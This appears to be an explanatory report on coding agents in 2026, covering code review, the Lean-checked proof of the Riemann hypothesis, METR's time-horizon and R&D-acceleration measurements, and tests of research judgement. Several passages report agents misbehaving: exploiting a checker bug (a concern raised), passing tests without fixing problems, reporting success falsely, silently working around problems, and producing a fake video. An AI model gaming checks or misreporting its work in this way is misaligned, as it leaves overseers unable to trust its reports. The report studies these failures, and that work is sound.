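How much a merge shows about the quality of code depends on how carefully the code was reviewed. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 mostly small Java projects. Pull requests written with an agent had a median of 93 changed lines, compared with 52 for human ones, but they were merged in a median of 36 minutes, compared with almost ten hours. In projects this small, the person who ran the agent probably often merged its work too.

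Counting reverts misses many problems because developers usually repair a faulty change instead of removing it. Bun's team fixed the port's regressions without reverting it, so the port would count as a complete success by this measure. Code that is slow or hard to understand may also stay in a program for years. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that developers reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human ones, but people may have given Codex safer tasks.

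Looking for bugs that appear later is more informative. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, in popular Python projects up to November 2025. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones, or less often. In a similar check, He and colleagues looked at whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes within a week. The developers opened more bug fixes after such changes, but also more new features, so they mostly seemed to be busier.

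These results make it unlikely that merged agent code is generally much buggier than human code. But in the Python projects, agents mostly worked on repetitive, well-defined tasks, and maintainers had already filtered out the changes they didn't want. None of these measures would have detected the problem with Maganti's first version of syntaqlite, which worked but was too confusing to build on.

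### How far review limits the work

In July and August 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those asked, 71% said their reviews now focused more on higher-level questions such as design, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem. Some developers submitted code without taking much responsibility for it, which left more work for the reviewer.

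Developers who used AI to review code did not find it easier to keep up than those who didn't. AI review may still save time, but this comparison could hide the benefit because the most overloaded people have the strongest reason to try it. The developers preferred strategies that gave reviewers more support or made authors do more checking before submitting code.

Open-source projects can't make strangers do this, and reviewers can no longer tell from an AI-written change how much its author understood. The Indian Express reports that the founder of Tldraw, a digital whiteboard company, stopped accepting code from outsiders in January 2026 after receiving many contributions that seemed to come from bots.

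Review is a bottleneck for teams that want a person to check every change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of changes with written human comments took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the increase. The company kept up by letting more changes skip that kind of review. Other teams could do the same if their tests were good enough to replace it, as Luu proposes.

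Faster review would not remove every limit on useful software. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, developers opened 2.5 times as many pull requests but produced only 1.3 times as many releases, and review is one of several steps in between. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests that companies move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. Somebody would still have to decide which programs are worth making, and the app stores already have many new ones that hardly anybody uses.

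## Researchers and agents on machine-checked proofs

When a company merges code that no person has read, it relies on tests that cover only part of what the code may do. Machine-checked proofs are also large bodies of code, but the computer checks every step. So experts could accept a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, one day after its release, although nobody had read it.

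### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A very short theorem looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The claim is `a + b = b + a`, for any two whole numbers. The proof comes after `:=` and simply applies a theorem already in Lean's library. If it had applied the theorem about multiplication instead, Lean would have rejected the file. Lean breaks every proof into elementary steps, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks each one against the rules of logic. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians soon began using it too. They now share a large library of Lean code called Mathlib.

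Lean is an exceptionally strong verifier for a coding agent because it rejects a proof with even one missing case. By contrast, Carlini's compiler passed 99% of its tests and still mistranslated programs.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a precise claim about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. He had used an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026). The timeline in his announcement runs from early October to 16 November.

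Alpöge brought unusual expertise to the work. He has a doctorate from Princeton, and after graduating from Harvard in 2014 he told an interviewer that he dreamed of solving this problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a fairly clear division of labour. Alpöge had a plan to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right full-scale version of that setting. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him, including the length of a chain of mathematical transformations on which the argument depends. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

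In a footnote, Alpöge says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warns that the description "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

This is very different from Maganti's experience with syntaqlite, where the agent did worst on the parts that Maganti understood least. Alpöge used a much newer model, but the verifier also mattered. Lean could show that Claude's steps were valid even where Alpöge couldn't judge them, while no test could show Maganti whether an architecture was good.

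The effect of Alpöge's guidance is hard to judge. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis when asked to, but had produced a new partial result. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined that result after Claude had found it. In the autumn Alpöge steered the work, but the model may also have improved, so comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much each mattered. The Lean files don't record who thought of what. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, though his admission that he hasn't mastered the argument makes his account more believable.

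### One day of checking

The proof consisted of 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, stating that the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid.

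Compiling was the simplest condition to test, and dozens of people compiled the files and got the same result. But code can compile without proving anything. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which works much like a stub for a missing function. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof. Reviewers had to notice the stubs in Bun's port themselves, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and that list includes `sorry` if the proof uses it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the list for this proof contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

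To test the third condition, volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved the same statement. This guards against a file whose theorem is named "Riemann hypothesis" but states something easier.

The last condition depends on the kernel, which is software and can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

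One protection is to use several checkers written separately, since they are unlikely to share a bug. The Lean Kernel Arena runs dozens of checkers, including some written in Rust, Haskell and TeX (a typesetting language), on the same tests. Breitner created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof assumes standard set theory. He had just finished con-leche when Alpöge's proof appeared.

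The checkers worked on an export of the proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes containing only the logical steps. Lean source files can run other code while they compile, so a malicious file might interfere with a check made at that stage, but the export can't run anything. Con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on a large computer, and another checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes. The older version of con-leche that came with Lean had stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because it did not support one type of definition in it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded this as "declined" rather than a failure.

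Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both used Claude Code to run these checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes Rubinstein's results. Claude therefore helped both to write the proof and to check it. This would be a serious weakness if anyone had to rely on an agent's report of the outcome, as Luu nearly did with Codex's fake video. But both mathematicians published enough for others to repeat the checks, and many people got the same result on their own computers.

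### What people still have to confirm

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an agent sets out to prove it but defines a prime number like this:

```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := n > 0
```

By this definition, every whole number above zero is prime. The "conjecture" is then trivial, because 4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5, and so on. Any kernel would correctly accept the proof because the statement as written is true, so a person has to notice that the definition is wrong.

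For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read very little. Mathlib's two-line statement, which Sutherland reproduces, says that the real part of the input is one-half wherever the function `riemannZeta` equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition of `riemannZeta` matters as much as these two lines. If the function were always 1, it would have no zeros and there would be nothing to prove. But both the statement and the definition belong to Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined them carefully. An agent that had written its own definitions could have accidentally made the problem easier.

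Alpöge's files contain four more theorems, which extend the result to a wider family of functions. Their statements are in the same files, so people had to check them separately, and Rubinstein explains why they correctly express the intended claims. Newspapers reported a proof of the "generalized Riemann hypothesis", a name that can mislead. Sutherland notes that the theorems cover only one family, the Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians have similar questions about others.

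Most software has nothing like this short statement. A complete specification of a C compiler would have to describe the whole language, and a mistake in it could be as hard to find as a mistake in the compiler. Maganti could not have written one for syntaqlite's public interface because he was still working out what the interface should be. In Luu's compression trial, some agents that used proof tools still wrote faulty code because the facts they proved didn't rule out the bug. Lean removes the problem of an imperfect test suite only where somebody can state exactly what they want.

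The kernel also doesn't check anything people write about a proof. Alpöge said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and several newspapers repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the figure a joke.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge wrote, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he expected others to simplify the argument a great deal. On 25 November, his colleague Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/220 of the original length. It had only 794 files, which averaged just under 100 lines each, about the same as before. Rubinstein and Sutherland repeated their checks on the new version, and it passed.

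Nearly all of the original length was therefore unnecessary. Deleting unused files can't alone explain the reduction, because every file except the main one was imported by at least one other, though some of their contents may still have been unused. A kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, so an agent working to pass that check has no reason to keep the proof short.

The number of lines is also a poor guide to how much a proof achieves. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, pointed to a Lean project that took 240 million lines to confirm the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 100 million, where nobody had doubted it. That is almost 14 times as many lines as Alpöge's proof of the whole hypothesis.

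Sernau and his colleagues could rewrite the proof quickly because they could check it completely. They could replace almost everything without making the proof any less correct, as long as the kernels accepted the new files and the five theorems stayed the same. In ordinary software, such a drastic change could alter the program's speed, its memory use or some behaviour that nobody had tested. Sumner's team had more than 60,000 tests and still found 19 regressions after porting Bun.

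Unreadable code also does less harm in a proof than in most software, because nobody needs to add features to a finished proof. Maganti threw away the first version of syntaqlite because he couldn't build on it. A finished proof still needs a little maintenance because Lean changes. One checker supplied with a newer version of Lean could not read files from the version Alpöge had used.

Mathematicians want more from a proof than knowing that a theorem is true, though. When they check the argument in an ordinary paper, they also learn why it works. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, expects to be convinced by any proof that Lean accepts, because "the computer is extraordinarily picky". But he said he did not understand the proof yet and still had "to do the work".

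Shorter code helps with this only up to a point. Sernau's group also released a readable edition, which at about 300,000 lines is four times as long as the compact one. Others are trying to explain the argument from the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean files. Rubinstein has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to draft a guide in ordinary mathematical language. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages, but it still relied on 13 assumptions that it did not prove. Lean can't check the guide's prose, so readers will have to check it themselves.

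### The partial result from August

People and Claude divided the work differently on the partial result from August. Claude found it while trying to settle the whole hypothesis, as requested, then offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and Furman studied the argument to understand what was new and how it related to earlier research. Meanwhile, another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean version, which passed the standard checking tool, according to Anthropic.

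On the full proof, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude took over as the argument moved beyond what he knew. He released that proof before he had studied it the way he and Furman studied the August result. Studying a proof this way gives a weaker guarantee than checking it in Lean, because experts sometimes miss errors in each other's papers. But it is how mathematicians come to understand a result well enough to explain it to others. It is practical only when the argument is short enough for a few people to work through.

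## Measuring capability: task length, benchmarks and research speed

Alpöge's success does not show how the same model would do on another job, or how far it is ahead of its predecessor. Carlini compared several models by repeating a compiler task, but only at writing compilers. A general measure needs many tasks and a common scale for their difficulty.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

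METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8) = 4). Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

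Next, METR puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs. A program can check whether each run succeeded, and people review any run in which the agent may have cheated.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which here predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to 20. The simplest curve of this kind is:

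```
p = 1 / (1 + t/h)
```

The chance of success is *p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*), where *t* is the time the task takes a human and *h* is the model's horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. A model with a horizon of 12 hours has an 80% chance on a three-hour task, because 1 / (1 + 3/12) = 0.8.

The steepness of this curve is only illustrative, since METR estimates it separately for each model. Real curves can be much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as just 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. In the formula above, the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% one. Raising *t/h* to the power of 0.6 gives a more realistic curve. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the two curves predict:

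| Human time | Chance of success, simple formula | Chance of success, flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% | 30% |

With the flatter curve, the model fails almost one time in five on tasks that take a person an hour, but completes some that take more than a week of full-time work.

### What the horizon leaves out

The horizon measures task difficulty. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

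A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying after a failure therefore often won't help.

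When measuring task length, METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent parts. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems would count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much of Bun's port was like this, with agents translating files and fixing compiler errors in parallel, so Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year can't be converted into a time horizon of thousands of hours.

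METR also times people who are new to the task, more like freelancers than engineers who have worked on the project for years. A task that takes them two hours might take the project's own developers much less time. This may help explain how models could do well in METR's tests and still slow down the experienced developers in its first productivity trial. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

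### The latest estimates

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was still the newest model on METR's list in August.

Long horizons are hard to measure because there are few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them are estimates. Suppose a model with the flatter curve above succeeds on 10 of 20 tasks that take about 12 hours. If it succeeded on one more, its success rate would rise to 55%, and its estimated horizon would rise from 12 hours to almost 17. METR's upper limit for the horizon of Opus 4.5, a much weaker model, was already more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

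METR enlarged its set of tasks in January. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models with the new set, and most of the results were within the old margins of error, but the trend became somewhat steeper (METR, 2026). Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*.

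If the horizon kept doubling at that rate, it would grow from 12 hours in February to about 55 to 70 hours by December. METR's tasks can't confirm or rule this out.

### Patches that pass but would not be merged

Most coding benchmarks report the share of tasks on which an agent's code passes the tests. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, agents have to fix real problems from open-source projects. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

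According to The Decoder, METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written changes. The share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic tests, according to a summary on daily.dev.

Maintainers don't always agree about good human work either, so METR also had them judge human-written solutions and adjusted the agents' scores accordingly. For example, if maintainers accept 70% of the human solutions and 35% of an agent's, the agent's adjusted score is 50%. Without this adjustment, some of the maintainers' inconsistency would count against the agents.

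Maintainers rejected changes for reasons including poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. In many cases, the agent's change passed the tests but did not fix the underlying problem. A maintainer who rejects such a change has found a bug that the tests missed, and the decision has little to do with taste.

The share of changes that maintainers would merge may also have risen more slowly than the benchmark scores, though METR has less evidence for this. Suppose one model passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks and maintainers would merge 25 of its changes, while its successor passes 70 and they would merge 30. The benchmark score would rise by 20 points, but maintainers would get only five more usable changes.

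Tests can also fail good solutions. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they can be too strict for judging other solutions to the same problem. A test might require the exact wording of an error message that the agent had never seen. A model's score can therefore be too low on some tasks and too high on others.

The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't treat its result as a basic limit on what they could do. A score of 60% also doesn't mean that an agent can finish 60% of a maintainer's work unaided.

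### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Research speed is a broader measure than any of these tests. If agents help with difficult work, an AI company that uses them heavily should improve its own models faster. METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

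METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

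Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

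METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier with the model Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Someone with only the public models would have had weaker evidence of any acceleration.

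METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part, in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers still mostly use the models as assistants.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, which is sensible given its productivity trials. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that people put little effort into their answers, and that one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

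The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and isn't confident about this.

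### The redactions and Anthropic's threshold

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

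Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also benefit from the same redactions.

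METR had also seen the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that figure but gave readers little idea of how close it was to 2. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

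The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks, after reading METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic had crossed it, but promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands under the policy.

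### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to predict when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon a model would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to estimate how much AI was speeding up engineers and extrapolate from that.

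METR's assessment then sharply changed the forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI alone is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. This is roughly 80% of a doubling if the causes of the speedup multiply, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

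Several simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's own more detailed model, which simulates many possible futures. Lifland and colleagues kept the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration.

Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. The February date therefore depends on a small, unusual subset of the original simulations. Progress may really have been surprisingly fast, but the model could also be flawed or METR's estimate could be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but reached no firm conclusion, and they warn that they published quickly.

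METR's report was the largest single influence on the new forecast, so the report and the forecast should not count as independent evidence. If the acceleration turned out to be 1.3 instead of 2, much of the reason for revising the forecast would disappear.

### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

An AI that replaced human researchers would also have to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this skill by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred.

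Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. At first, their preferences matched only 53% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some had misread a proposal. After the discussions, they agreed on 68% of the preferences they felt strongly about.

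For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers would rank the two proposals the same way in 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all of them had been guessing independently, there would have been roughly a 40% chance that at least one reached 60%, so Fable 5's result could be luck. However, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved by the same amount in a harder version of the test.

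Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with judging research. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though the instructions warned against this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which would mean it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that removing the question improved the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

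Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict which proposals a few researchers like. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to good research, and the experts' first impressions barely agreed.

### Does success on checkable tasks predict judgement?

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the top of general benchmarks in August 2026 but near chance on TASTE, which is some evidence that a model can do well on general benchmarks without the ability TASTE measures. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds a similar gap in ordinary use of GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. But TASTE is too small to show how closely the abilities are related. Nearly every model scores within the range of guessing, so there is little real variation to compare with their other results.

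A more direct test is to have agents do the research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team led from Princeton gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for models and computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals on the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. In their own reviews, the agents found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but mostly responded by adding caveats, even though they had time left and had spent less than half of their model budget. The result can't give a reliable failure rate, because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew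 that an AI had written them. But the agents' logs show poor decisions that a reviewer's preference for human work wouldn't explain.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in four fields published in 2026. In blind reviews, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected chance of success. The proposals that no human paper resembled did worst, which suggests that the models were not finding good ideas that people had overlooked.

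Judgement may be several skills, though. A model could be good at choosing the next experiment on a well-defined problem but bad at deciding which problems matter.

Poor judgement also costs less when ideas are cheap to test. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, compared with one in 20 of an agent's. The agent needs 15 more tests on average per success. At $100 a test this adds $1,500, which a company might pay to save a researcher's time. If each test is a $1 million training run, the extra cost is $15 million, and the expert's judgement is worth a great deal.

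Anthropic could therefore double its pace even if its models have poor judgement, as long as its researchers choose the expensive experiments and agents do much of the remaining work. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Replacing the researchers is a harder test. In the middle case of the simulations that Lifland and colleagues kept, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the results from TASTE and the Princeton team, unless improving a model depends mostly on choosing the next experiment on well-defined problems, or the unreleased models are much better than the public ones.

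## Do these projects show general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some people think it already exists, and they often point to coding as evidence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. She noted that Claude could write code about as well as the company's top engineers.

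Getting from a finished software project to general intelligence takes four steps:

1. Agents finished a hard project.
2. The model deserves the credit, rather than the expert or the harness.
3. The work required general ability, and skill at programming would not have been enough.
4. That ability extends beyond software.

The evidence gets weaker with each step.

### How much credit the model deserves

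Agents have finished some hard projects. People use the Rust version of Bun every day, and several independent checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the model. *Claude Code is the Biggest AI Development Since ChatGPT* (Miessler, 2025) calls the agent "proto-AGI" but attributes its success to "scaffolding, not model IQ", where scaffolding means the harness.

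Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that evaluators should test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and a model tested alone may behave differently from the product people use. The researchers admit that under this approach a model's apparent intelligence depends on its harness, the software around the model, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

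By this standard, Claude Code is part of the system because it comes with the product. Carlini built the harness around GCC for one project, so it is not part of the system, and some of the credit for the compiler is his.

Experts also chose designs and corrected mistakes. An engineer who follows an architect's plan is still generally intelligent, but a good engineer tells the architect when the plan isn't working. On SkyWalking, Claude often worked around such problems without telling Wu.

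The clearest evidence of the model's own ability comes from projects where nobody helped it, and the best example is the JavaScript engine that Claude Fable 5 wrote from a single prompt. There is no equally good evidence for programs whose design is still unsettled, as syntaqlite's was.

### Programming skill or general ability?

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that a high benchmark score shows skill, which a model can get from enough training data without any general ability to reason. Carlini's compiler fits this explanation well because the model that wrote it had probably seen the code of several other compilers in training.

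New mathematics is harder to explain as memorisation. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude could not have memorised a proof. In May 2026, AI also disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers this a real conceptual advance. The AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

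These results rule out simple copying. They are weaker evidence about how broad the models' abilities are, because mathematics and programming suit models for the same reasons. Both have an enormous written record, and a computer can check much of the work.

### From code to other work

Most office work happens in software, so an agent that can write code can in principle do much of it. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, tested this with a fictional company that kept its sales, stock and staff records in Odoo, a business program. In one task, the agent had to supply chairs to two customers within their budgets and deadlines while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. The agent worked entirely by writing and running code.

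With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, but its performance broke down as the number of decisions and constraints grew. When the policy was to order only from American suppliers, the agent looked for names containing words such as "American" or "Northern" instead of checking the suppliers' addresses. It almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded.

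Ivanov and colleagues think the feedback was part of the problem. Faulty code produced an error message, but an order that broke company policy usually went through without warning. Newer models may do much better than the two tested, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but a lot of office work will still lack a verifier.

Human engineers also rely on compilers and tests, so an agent's need for such checks doesn't rule out general intelligence. But no test could show that syntaqlite's public interface was bad, and Maganti could see the problem when the agent couldn't. An agent's success on work that can be checked automatically is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on work that can't.

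Another way to study the question comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the scores have in common "general intelligence". In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar common factor in language models' scores. On five benchmarks, one of which tested coding, a single factor explained 90% of the variation between 19 models. In people, the figure is typically 40–60%.

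Strong correlations between benchmark scores could mean that a model that is good at coding is usually good at everything. They could also arise because newer models beat older ones on nearly every benchmark, which would produce such correlations even between unrelated skills. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated in a primary school because older children are taller and know more words.

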